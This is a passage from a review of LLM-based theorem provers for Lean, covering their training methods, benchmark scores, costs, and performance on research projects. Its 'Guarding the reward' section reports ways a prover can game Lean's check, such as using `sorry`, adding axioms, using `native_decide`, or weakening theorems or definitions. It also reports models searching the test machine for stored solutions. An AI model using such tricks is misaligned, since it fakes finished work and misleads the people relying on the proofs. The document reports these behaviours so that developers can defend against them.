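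  have h2 : ∀ k : ℤ, 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and each `sorry` marks a gap. The plan is to write n as 2k + 1, so that n² − 1 equals 4k(k + 1), and then use the fact that k or k + 1 is even. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters worked on the gaps one at a time. When it filled them all, the result was a complete proof, often of a theorem it could not prove all at once.

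The team used each subgoal as a separate training statement, in one version with the earlier subgoals as assumptions and in another without them. They also collected a few hundred hard theorems that the small prover could prove only one subgoal at a time, and joined each assembled proof to DeepSeek-V3's prose reasoning. The final model, which has 671 billion parameters, learned from these examples to reason in prose before writing Lean.

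The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using 256 theorems per round and 32 attempts at each. The model's proofs often departed from its plan, so early in training the researchers penalised proofs that left out planned steps. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

Reasoning in prose before writing the Lean proof raised the model's success rate on miniF2F from 73.8% to 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem, though it used about nine times as many tokens. So a good part of this prover's skill came from reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. A general model wrote the plans, and Lean checked whether they worked.

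Lin and colleagues put more effort into getting problems of the right difficulty. A failed proof may still reach a sensible intermediate goal, so they used a Lean tactic called `extract_goal` to turn such goals into separate theorems. They also added the negation of each theorem, since the goal might be false. In addition, they had Qwen3-32B write easier versions of the problems that the prover had failed and harder versions of those it had solved. Another model translated these into Lean, and a filter removed those that looked trivial and replaced those that looked wrong with their negations.

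Their other main addition was self-correction, in which the prover reads Lean's error messages and revises its proof. During reinforcement learning, half of the tasks were to write a whole proof and half were to repair a failed one. Revision worked much less well when the researchers withheld the error messages, so the benefit came partly from the messages and not just from having another try. On miniF2F, 32 attempts per problem with up to five revisions each solved 92.7% of the problems, slightly more than the 92.2% solved with 8,192 attempts and no revisions.

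To prepare their prover to correct its own mistakes, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, a failed proof, Lean's errors and a correct proof. They asked Claude to explain the mistake as though it were checking its own work and had not seen the correct proof. They then trained the prover on these explanations before starting reinforcement learning.

### Provers that use tools

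ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 works lemma by lemma. This catches mistakes earlier than checking only the finished proof, and uses less computation for exchanges with Lean than calling it after every tactic. The model can check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib for a relevant theorem, or run a Python script to test a guess. The system stores each accepted lemma so the model can cite it later without rewriting it. Each attempt allows up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens.

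The developers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of tool use, then gave it a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. They used an algorithm called VAPO, which uses a second network's predictions to help evaluate attempts rather than only comparing them within a group. They still removed every theorem that the starting model could not prove under any prompt.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the success rate on the training theorems rose from about 50% to nearly 90% over more than 1,000 training steps. The average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and from 15 tool calls to 10. Later versions also searched Mathlib less while proving more, which the ByteDance team attributes partly to the model having learned what it used to look up. Knowing the library well is useful for writing Lean, but it is different from having better mathematical ideas.

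A separate model turns prose proofs into skeletons like DeepSeek's. The team trained this model with reinforcement learning too, but compiling in Lean was not a sufficient test, because a skeleton full of `sorry` can compile even if its lemmas are false. The reward therefore also required at least three lemmas and a high score from a language model, which assessed, among other things, whether the lemmas were easier than the theorem. If a prover working in prose found any lemma to be false, the skeleton failed. The complete system splits any lemma it cannot prove into smaller ones, and rewrites the skeleton if it disproves a lemma.

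Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 with mid-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage used CISPO, an algorithm that limits the weight of any one token in an update. Training covered both single theorems and longer tasks in a file system.

The file-system tasks include finishing partial proofs in an existing project and building the lemmas they need. Some tasks run longer than the model's context (the text it can take in at once), so the model learns to continue from a condensed version of its earlier work. After training, it used 2.7 million tokens and condensed its context 22 times to complete one proof about the running time of a data structure.

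Leanstral's training recipe is the closest of these to the daily work of a formalisation project. Mistral AI did not publish how much each stage contributed, so it is hard to tell how much the file-system training helped or whether mid-training was worthwhile.

### New proofs or only more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning enables a model to prove theorems it couldn't prove before, or only to find proofs in fewer attempts. Lean can identify one correct proof among a thousand attempts, so a model that needs only ten attempts uses less compute but may not be able to prove anything new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model's output on correct answers it could already produce. In their experiments, trained models did better than the originals when given a few attempts but worse when given many.

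*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested this in Lean. It took the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before reinforcement learning and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when given between 1 and 16 attempts. Its advantage shrank with more attempts, and at large numbers (the tests went up to 512) it did worse than the original.

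Some arithmetic shows why this can happen. If a model proves a theorem with probability p in one attempt, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct proof by 1.2. For a theorem with p = 1/2, the success rate rises from 50% to 60% with one attempt, but with 512 attempts success was already almost certain. For a theorem with p = 1/512, the success rate hardly changes with one attempt (0.20% to 0.23%), but rises from 63% to 70% with 512. Gains at large N therefore have to come from proofs that the model rarely finds.

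He and colleagues found that GRPO neglects the correct proofs a model is least likely to write. They compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. The most likely proofs usually became more likely, while the rarest almost never did. The formula for the advantage doesn't explain this difference, so they suspect the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) causes it.

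To fix this, they reduced the reward for likely proofs. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and nearly 1 if it is the least likely. In a larger run that combined this with extra optimisation steps, success on the held-out theorems rose from 78.3% to 84.3% with 32 attempts, and from 83.1% to 88.8% with 128. On miniF2F, the gain with 128 attempts was only 1.4 points.

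In the same comparison, DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of the prover, trained with ordinary GRPO, also beat the starting model with 128 attempts, by 87.5% to 83.1% on the held-out theorems and by 51.2% to 49.2% on miniF2F. DeepSeek did not release its training data, so the held-out theorems may not have been new to that model, and a decline could still appear beyond 128 attempts. Even so, ordinary GRPO evidently doesn't always hurt performance within that range. The models trained by He and colleagues wrote proofs that were nearly all under 512 tokens, and the researchers warn that models that reason at length may behave differently.

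Two later training methods give mixed evidence. Lin and colleagues found that the success rate with one attempt rose late in training while the rate with 32 attempts fell. They countered the fall by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the model before training. Further reinforcement learning then left the 32-attempt score about level for whole proofs but kept raising it for self-correction, probably because the model had seen few good examples of correction before. ByteDance found that Seed-Prover 1.5 improved on 200 Putnam problems throughout training, both with 8 single attempts and when each of the 8 could restart several times. These numbers of attempts are small next to 512, so the results are weak evidence of what the starting model might have proved with more tries.

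The best evidence that training can enable a prover to find proofs it otherwise could not is still the older experiment with inequalities by Polu and colleagues, where retraining produced proofs that repeated search alone did not find. They ran many rounds over problems of graded difficulty, while He and colleagues made a single pass over theorems that existing provers were mostly known to be able to prove. However, failing to find a proof shows only that the prover could not find it with a given amount of search, since a language model gives some small probability to almost any text. It seems likely that one round of training mainly makes a prover more reliable, and that over many rounds this reliability lets it prove harder theorems, provided someone supplies problems of intermediate difficulty.

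### Guarding the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and a model can sometimes get Lean to accept its output without a real proof. The simplest trick is `sorry`, which compiles with only a warning. Zhang and colleagues ignored warnings about redundant steps, which are harmless, but ignoring every warning would reward unfinished proofs. A model might also add an axiom that assumes the result, or use a command such as `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check. The ByteDance team deliberately avoided that command on the 2025 Putnam problems.

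A model that can edit the project's files has more ways to pass without proving the original theorem, because it can weaken the theorem or change a definition the theorem depends on. Mistral AI therefore ends each such training task by running a separate program that compares the result with a list of the theorems the model was supposed to prove.

Flaws in the statements are harder to guard against. Lean gives every operation a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, so 1/0 and the square root of a negative number both equal 0. If a translated problem doesn't exclude such cases, the claim may become false, or it may have a trivial proof that doesn't address the original problem. Lean accepts such a proof, so a prover that finds it gets the full reward.

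## How well do trained provers solve competition and textbook problems?

The best trained provers now solve almost every contest problem in the standard test sets and most graduate-level algebra problems. Leanstral 1.5, released in July 2026, proved every theorem in miniF2F, 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench and 87 of the 100 in FATE-H. It proved only 34 of the 100 in FATE-X, whose algebra problems are harder, though a general model using Lean as a tool has since proved 90. These scores depend heavily on how much computation a system can use and on what it receives besides the formal statement, so many published comparisons are less informative than they look.

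### What the benchmarks contain

miniF2F, the set of school and olympiad problems, has 488 formal statements, half for testing and half for developers to tune their systems on. An easy exercise counts as much as an olympiad problem.

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 640 Putnam problems translated by hand into formal languages, and the Lean set has since grown to 672. In a talk that year, Tsoukalas and colleagues noted that the problems draw on most of the undergraduate curriculum, including analysis and abstract algebra. The problems are also hard for people, and the median contest score is usually zero out of 120.

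FATE-H and FATE-X each have 100 problems in abstract and commutative algebra. FATE-H is at the level of honours exams and graduate courses, and FATE-X is at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above. In *FATE*, PhD students and postdocs in algebra each had two and a half hours to try five of the problems in prose. They solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they tried and 21% of the FATE-X problems.

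### Scores since 2024

The table gives some of the highest reported scores. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are out of date and show only how quickly the field has moved.

| Benchmark | 2024 | 2025 | Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 68.4% (HunyuanProver) | 99.6% (Seed-Prover) | 100% | – |
| PutnamBench | 1 of 640 | 637 of 672 (Aleph) | 587 of 672 | 672 of 672 (Aleph and others) |
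| FATE-H | – | 80 of 100 (Seed-Prover 1.5) | 87 of 100 | – |
| FATE-X | – | 33 of 100 (Seed-Prover 1.5) | 34 of 100 | 90 of 100 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

A prover can do well on miniF2F and still solve few PutnamBench problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) introduced an open prover that solved 93% of miniF2F's test problems but only 14% of PutnamBench's, or 93 problems. The prover still beat Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 86, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved 47.

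Scores on FATE rose partly because the models were tested under different conditions. When *FATE* appeared in November 2025, the best of eight models solved 3 problems in FATE-H with 64 attempts at each, and none solved any in FATE-X. A month later, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X. The eight models had to write each proof in one go, without seeing Lean's error messages, while Seed-Prover could check lemmas and search Mathlib as it worked. DeepSeek-R1's prose reasoning on FATE-H was mostly correct, but none of its Lean proofs compiled. The most common problems were invented lemma names and poor command of Lean, both of which a prover can often fix if it sees the error messages.

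General models have since overtaken Leanstral on the harder sets. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple program, also called h1, that gives a general model a Lean file, search tools and error messages, and keeps it working until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. With h1, GPT-5.5 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in one run each, and further runs solved the last two. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems in FATE-X. OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, when these results appeared in October 2026, so 90 is unlikely to be the limit.

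Progress with general coding agents was fast. In December 2025, the best setup in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) found 213 PutnamBench proofs, which would have put it third on the leaderboard. By September 2026, five systems had solved all 672 problems, according to the references in *Numina Fuse* by Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026).

### What a score costs

Mistral AI's fuller results for Leanstral on PutnamBench, with eight attempts at each problem, show how much a score can depend on the budget:

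| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved (of 672) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

At the highest setting, the model could use up to 32 million tokens on one problem. Its score rose thirteenfold with no further training, so a prover's score means little unless its token budget is also reported. Returns diminished, and the last fourfold increase in the budget added only 94 solved problems.

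Systems also differ in what counts as one attempt. In a single attempt, Goedel-Architect, which splits a theorem into lemmas and assigns them to separate agents, can revise its plan up to 16 times. AxProverBase, a simpler system, is allowed 50 rounds of work. Results for both are reported as pass@1. Moalla and colleagues recommend comparing costs instead. Some of their own successful single attempts ran for as long as 95 hours.

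Results also depend on the software around the model. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 sampled Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets the model make small edits and see the errors after each one.

In the next table, "average cost" is the reported or estimated cost per problem on PutnamBench.

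| System | Solved (of 672) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with h1 | 598 | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, given prose proofs | 597 | $1.47 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | about $4 |
| GPT-5.5 with h1 | 672 | $17.86 |
| Aleph | 672 | about $74 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, high setting | 580 | $300 or more |

The cost figure for Seed-Prover is Mistral AI's estimate for a competitor, based on a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem. Even if the estimate is several times too high, Leanstral solved slightly more problems for much less money.

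The last few problems are by far the most expensive. In December 2025 the company Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph, which it fine-tuned to prove properties of computer programs, had solved 637 problems at about $54 each. *Aleph prover*, the company's August 2026 report, gives a total of $49,714 for all 672. The final 35 problems, 5% of the set, therefore cost roughly $440 each and account for nearly a third of the total. A mathematician who wants one particular lemma proved should not expect to pay the average price, since the lemma may be among the hard ones.

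### Proofs, answers and other help

Some systems receive more than a formal statement. Goedel-Architect achieved its best result using prose proofs, which another model can supply. A system given a correct prose proof still has to fill in details and translate the argument into Lean, but it doesn't have to find the main idea. For this reason, Mistral AI compared Leanstral with the version of Goedel-Architect that receives no prose proofs. Aleph received the English version of each problem, which reveals less than a proof but can show the intended meaning of a badly translated statement.

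Many Putnam problems also ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of x(7 − x) when x is an integer. In Lean, it might look like this:

```
abbrev best : ℤ := 12

theorem largest :
    IsGreatest {y : ℤ | ∃ x : ℤ, y = x * (7 - x)} best := by
  sorry
```

Here the prover receives the answer, 12, and only has to prove that it is correct. In the harder version, `sorry` replaces the 12 as well, and the prover has to work out the answer first. PutnamBench allows both versions. Asher and colleagues note that at least one of the five systems with a perfect score worked without the answers. Its 672 is a stronger result than the same score with the answers supplied.

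Seeing Lean's error messages can also raise a model's score substantially. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F. They compared 32 independent attempts with up to 32 rounds in which the model saw the errors from its previous attempt. An earlier version of Leanstral scored 28 points higher with the errors, and the average gain was about 8 points. On 50 problems from miniCTX, a benchmark in which each theorem comes with its own definitions and lemmas, models did slightly worse on average with the errors.

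### Faulty statements and familiar problems

Benchmarks contain misformalisations too. While working on PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 formal statements that did not match the English problems, about 4% of the set. Staff at Logical Intelligence checked its corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. Before the corrections, some of the statements may have been false, which would have made a perfect score impossible.

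Errors that make a problem easier, such as contradictory assumptions, are harder to notice because people have little reason to recheck a solved problem. A perfect score on PutnamBench therefore shows that every formal statement in the corrected set has a proof, but not that every statement matches the original problem.

Models may also have seen the test problems or their solutions during training, which is known as contamination. Solutions to old Putnam problems have been public for years, and FATE's problems come from textbooks, exams and research papers. PutnamBench leaves out Lean proofs to limit contamination, as George Tsoukalas explained on the Lean community's forum in 2024. A model that remembers a prose solution still has to write it in Lean, but its success is then evidence of skill at formalisation more than at finding proofs.

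Researchers do not know how much contamination has raised the scores, because developers rarely publish their training data. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure it for the general models they tested. They also saw models use Lean to search the test machine's files for a stored solution, but none was there.

Two studies suggest that provers may be too closely adapted to familiar benchmarks. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that provers failed altered versions of some miniF2F problems they had solved in their original form. Alterations can make a problem harder, so these failures do not prove memorisation. Klingner and colleagues found that Leanstral and the Goedel provers did reasonably well on miniF2F but trailed every general model on miniCTX, by more than 20 points with 32 independent attempts. They suspect overfitting to benchmarks that provide little context. The samples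 were small, and the Goedel models gave suspiciously similar answers on every attempt, probably because of a faulty setting.

Testing on new problems is the best protection against contamination. GPT-5.6 Sol predates the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and with h1 it proved all six of that year's problems in Lean for about $8 each. Six problems are too few to estimate ability precisely, but memorised solutions can't explain the result.

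### Harder algebra

Leanstral's score falls from 87 on FATE-H to 34 on FATE-X. The mathematics may be harder, or Mathlib may cover less of it. In FATE-X, 38 problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked when the benchmark appeared. These problems add an average of 2.4 definitions each, for objects such as Gorenstein rings (a class studied in commutative algebra). Lean can use a new definition immediately, but Mathlib has no lemmas about it, so the prover must first prove basic facts that it could normally look up.

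Much of the drop must come from harder mathematics, because missing definitions cannot account for all of it. Leanstral failed on 66 problems in FATE-X. Even if those included all 38 with new definitions, it also failed on at least 28 of the other 62, a failure rate of at least 45%, compared with 13% on FATE-H. The people who tried the problems in prose did not need Mathlib, and their success rate fell by 52 points, almost the same as Leanstral's 53.

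Both obstacles can be overcome, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems. It failed on only ten, so it must have solved at least 28 of the 38 that need new definitions. With the same tools, it proved only 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which Moalla and colleagues describe as being at the level of PhD qualifying exams, so success on one set of graduate problems evidently doesn't guarantee success on another.

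### Where benchmark problems are easier than research

All four benchmarks supply the formal statements, which can take a lot of work to write. For FATE-H and FATE-X, five Lean specialists formalised the 200 problems in five workshops of more than five hours each. Two reviewers then spent over 20 hours each checking and correcting the results. A mathematician with a new question would have to formalise it or trust a model to do so.

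Benchmark problems also have proofs, apart from the occasional faulty statement. In h1, the model is instructed never to give up, however hard the problem seems. That is good advice on a benchmark, where persistence costs only money, but a researcher whose conjecture may be false also needs to know when to stop. Apart from the new definitions in FATE-X, Mathlib already has the concepts needed to state the problems, along with many useful lemmas.

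Jiang and colleagues conclude that near-perfect scores on miniF2F leave little room for improvement on that benchmark, but do not show that formal proving is close to solved. The same now applies to PutnamBench. Lean's website hosts a newer benchmark, lean-eval, for problems meant to be hard but usually not open. Its organisers prefer problems with a public prose solution, and want statements that rely mostly on existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup.

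## Do the gains carry over to research projects written in Lean?

The gains carry over only partly for specialised provers, which do much worse in research projects than on contest problems. In October 2025, the best of them proved only 10.3% of the main theorems in six such projects. General models that can run Lean and read its errors have since reached 87% on two of the six, though under easier conditions. Most of these tests require one proof at a time, and there is less evidence about the longer tasks that take up much of a formalisation project.

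### What changes inside a project

Unlike most contest problems, a lemma in a research project often depends on definitions that exist nowhere else. The example below follows a definition in *LAMP* by Srinivasan and Patawar (2026), which covers the combinatorics of words, a field missing from Mathlib:

```
def IsBorder {α : Type} (b w : List α) : Prop :=
  b <+: w ∧ b <:+ w ∧ b.length < w.length

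theorem IsBorder.trans {α : Type} {a b w : List α}
    (h₁ : IsBorder a b) (h₂ : IsBorder b w) : IsBorder a w := by
  obtain ⟨p, s, l⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨p', s', l'⟩ := h₂
  exact ⟨p.trans p', s.trans s', l.trans l'⟩
```

A border of a word is a shorter word that appears at both its start and its end. The theorem is that a border of a border of a word is also a border of the word. For example, "a" is a border of "aba", and "aba" is a border of "abacaba", so "a" is a border of "abacaba". The symbols `<+:` and `<:+` mean "is a prefix of" and "is a suffix of". The proof splits each assumption into its three conditions and chains them together. It is easy given the definition of `IsBorder`, but a prover has to get that definition from the project's own files.

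A large project has hundreds of definitions and lemmas like these, spread over many files. A later proof may be short only because someone has already proved the right lemma, so the prover has to find that lemma and determine that it applies. The relevant text may be too long for the prover to use well, or it may be in a file that isn't included in the prover's input.

Each project also depends on a specific version of Lean and Mathlib, which it may keep for months, so a prover trained on a different version may use lemmas that the project's version lacks.

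### Main theorems and small lemmas

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) is a benchmark of 613 theorems from six Lean projects, including those on Carleson's theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It uses only theorems that appear in each project's blueprint, a prose plan of the proof that links its statements to their Lean versions. These theorems are the main steps of the argument, and their human-written proofs average 16.6 lines, compared with 6.6 for auxiliary lemmas. On average, auxiliary lemmas make up about two thirds of a project's theorems.

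In normal mode, a prover could use the other blueprint theorems but had to do without the auxiliary lemmas. In easy mode, it had both. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did best among the five models tested, with 128 attempts at each theorem:

| What the prover received | Normal mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement only | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| Formal statement and prose proof | 10.3% | 16.7% |

The same model solved 75.6% of miniF2F with only 32 attempts. Access to the auxiliary lemmas added about six points, and a prose proof added two or less, so neither came close to closing the gap with miniF2F. Some of the prose proofs were terse and referred to results elsewhere in the project, which may be why they helped so little.

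Scores were lower on harder projects, where the human proofs were longer. The model scored 32.1% on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, where the human proofs averaged 8.8 lines. On Carleson's theorem, where the human proofs averaged 27 lines, no model proved more than 3 of the 110 theorems (2.73%).

These figures are for small provers in 2025. Poiroux and colleagues did not test the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and they expected their results to understate what was possible even then.

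Results also depend on which theorems a benchmark takes from a project. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) tests the same 7-billion-parameter prover on miniCTX-v2, which draws on seven Lean projects and includes auxiliary lemmas. With just 16 attempts, the prover solved 42% of the problems from the Carleson project. It could have helped someone working on that project with many of the small lemmas, but with almost none of the main steps.

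### Definitions that differ from Mathlib's

Research projects tend to have both harder theorems and less familiar definitions, so the two effects are hard to separate. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them using 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*. The companion builds many objects from scratch, including the natural numbers, and the benchmark pairs each exercise with an equivalent version that uses Mathlib's definitions. If a prover succeeds on one version and fails on the other, the mathematical content of the exercise cannot be the reason.

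This works only if the pairs are equivalent. GPT-5.1 translated the exercises, Lean checked that the translations compiled, and GPT-5.1 then compared the meanings. Human reviewers still found and corrected problems in 33 of the translations.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
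| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

The specialised provers lost 23 to 33 points with Tao's definitions, and the general models lost 13 to 23. GPT-5.1 did better on Tao's version with 8 attempts than any of the specialised provers did with 128.

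The loss grew with the number of new definitions. On exercises that needed none, the provers averaged about 67% with Tao's version and 68% with Mathlib's. On exercises that needed ten or more, they averaged 6% with Tao's version and 53% with Mathlib's.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers generalise poorly to unfamiliar definitions. They are probably right, but the pairs don't fully isolate unfamiliarity, because replacing a definition also removes the library built on it. One exercise is to prove that if P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every m, and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. The larger Goedel prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and the prover first had to derive basic facts about order that Mathlib already contains. A person given the same prompt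 would also have had extra work, because it included only what Lean needed to compile the statement.

*LAMP* gives some idea of how models perform when the supporting material is supplied. Its library defines words as ordinary Lean lists, so Mathlib's many lemmas about lists still apply, and every system received the same information about the new definitions. On 90 theorems, with one attempt at each, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 8.9%, Kimina-Prover 3.3% and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B 1.1%. The general-purpose model Kimi K2.6 proved 58.9% without any tools.

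This suggests that the provers are bad at using new definitions even when they have them, but the size of the gap is hard to trust. Kimi is far larger than any of the three provers. Srinivasan and Patawar also checked their setup on ten miniF2F problems, and the larger Goedel prover solved only two while the smaller one solved six. Some of the larger prover's failures may therefore have come from how they ran it.

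### Filling gaps in live projects

In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 5,663 gaps marked `sorry` from 78 active projects and tested models on 1,000 recent ones. Of these, 562 came from formalisation projects and 216 from teaching materials. A model had to fill one gap, which could be a whole proof or a single step. This is closer to daily work than reproving finished theorems, and the model is less likely to have memorised the answer.

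| System | One attempt | 32 independent attempts | Up to 16 rounds with Lean's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's automatic tactics | 8.4% | – | – |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | – | 11.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3 with library search | – | – | 30.3% |

The specialised provers did relatively better on gaps from benchmark repositories than on those from other projects. Letson and colleagues suggest that the provers' reinforcement learning focused too heavily on contests. The format may also have hurt the provers, since they had learned to prove whole theorems rather than fill gaps inside proofs.

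Error messages helped much more than extra attempts, raising Claude's score by almost 12 points with half as many tries. Still, revision can get stuck if the first attempt is bad enough. Liu and colleagues took ten failed proofs of one lemma from the Carleson project and had a model revise each in five runs of up to 32 revisions. Some of the proofs usually needed only a few revisions, while others almost never led to a correct proof. Their own system therefore starts again with new proofs when revision stops helping.

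One gap from a project on Brownian motion shows why local definitions matter. The project defines a càdlàg function as one that is continuous from the right and has limits from the left. The task was to prove that the squared norm of such a function is also càdlàg. Goedel-Prover outlined a proof but left `sorry` in each part. Gemini with library search cited a lemma that does not exist. Without the search tool, Gemini used the definition and proved its two conditions directly. Search helped on average, but here it seems to have kept Gemini from using a definition it already had.

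Together, the systems filled 35.7% of the gaps. Nobody knows how many of the rest can be filled, because an unfinished project may contain false statements. The rules also prevented models from importing more of the library or adding separate lemmas, both of which a human contributor could do.

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested still smaller steps, using 4,937 subgoals extracted from two Lean libraries on optimisation and probability. The human proof was a single line for 3,924 of them. The best prover, STP, solved only 27.0% with one attempt and 63.2% with 32 attempts. Lean's automatic tactics, tried one after another, solved 48.7%. The human proofs are mostly so short that mathematical difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

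Reasoning in prose before writing Lean helps provers on contest problems, but it hurt here. With 32 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 62.1% when it wrote Lean straight away and 39.5% when it reasoned first. On TaoBench's Mathlib statements, the same model solved 69.3% with reasoning and 54.7% without. Reasoning may have hurt here because proving a small step depends more on finding the right lemma or tactic than on planning.

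Supplying the right lemmas helped some models but not others. On subgoals that needed particular lemmas, giving DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only those lemmas raised its score from 58.4% to 71.9% when it ran without prose reasoning. When the needed lemmas were mixed with irrelevant ones in a list of 20, it scored 65.8%. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B did not benefit from either list. Missing context is therefore part of the problem, but some provers do not use the context they have.

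Yang and colleagues also ran one round of expert iteration on about 88,000 subgoals from Mathlib and four other projects. Both provers they trained improved substantially on the two test libraries, especially when given only one attempt per problem. Neither library was in the training set, which is encouraging for training on project code. But the same extraction tool produced the training and test problems, so part of the improvement may come from learning their shared format.

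### Larger pieces of work

FLTEval, the benchmark built from changes to the Fermat's Last Theorem project, is closer to the work contributors do. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and 43.2% with eight, compared with 21.9% and 31.9% for the previous version. It reports 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, without saying how many attempts Claude had, and says Leanstral cost a seventh as much. If Claude had only one attempt, it did much better than Leanstral 1.5 did with one.

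Leanstral's training included tasks of this kind, so its result suggests that a specialised prover can learn project work. Small provers without such training have done much worse on other project benchmarks, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about general models in late 2026, because Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model.

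In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues tested how much a model depends on someone else's plan. Their benchmark has 110 theorems, mostly well-known results such as the Banach–Mazur theorem, and they tested models on 20 of them. The models received the formal statement alone, with intermediate lemmas stated in Lean, or with a prose proof. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 40% of the theorems without help and 70% with either kind of help. It was faster with the Lean lemmas because it didn't have to translate the argument into Lean first.

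The prose proofs helped Claude far more than such proofs had helped the small prover in RLMEval. Claude is a much stronger model, but the proofs it received were also clearer than a typical project blueprint, because Cao and colleagues had rewritten them wherever an earlier agent had trouble following them.

With help, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude. Without help, DeepSeek worked for much longer and proved more theorems than Claude had with the Lean lemmas. Cao and colleagues think Claude stopped too early. If so, part of the apparent need for guidance is a lack of persistence, though 20 theorems are too few to be sure. Leanstral filled some gaps inside proofs but completed very few theorems.

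### Remembered names and changing versions

Provers might also do badly in projects because they rely on remembered names. A model that has seen `add_comm` thousands of times may know when to use it without reasoning it out, but it gets no such help from a project's own lemma names. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that develops arithmetic from the Peano axioms. Li replaced the names of its definitions, axioms and theorems with increasingly random strings but kept the logic of the 68 problems the same. Each prompt included the definitions, earlier theorems and permitted tactics.

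DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy, which suggests that it does not depend mainly on names. The general reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant loss either, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did lose accuracy. All five models took longer to answer, so they had been making some use of the names.

This makes it unlikely that the specialised provers struggle mainly because they rely on remembered names, at least in elementary arithmetic. TaoBench also uses natural numbers built from scratch, and provers did badly there. One difference is that Li supplied the earlier theorems, while TaoBench supplied only what each statement needed. Having a small, complete set of lemmas may matter more than recognising their names. However, the problems in the game are easy, and the renamed theory still has the familiar structure of arithmetic. The models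 could have recognised that structure, although none mentioned it.

Changes to the library are still a plausible cause, but nobody has measured their effect properly. Letson and colleagues note that the specialised provers they tested were trained on older versions of Lean. Poiroux and colleagues adapted their software to 41 versions of Lean so that they could run projects of different ages, but none of these studies ran the same prover on the same theorems under two versions. In RLMEval, scores were highest on the project with the oldest version of Lean, so difficulty mattered more than version there.

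Version problems should also be among the easiest to fix, since a model given the error message for a renamed lemma can search for the new name. Such fixes may account for some of the benefit of error messages in SorryDB, but the messages also reveal mistakes unrelated to versions.

### What newer models have closed
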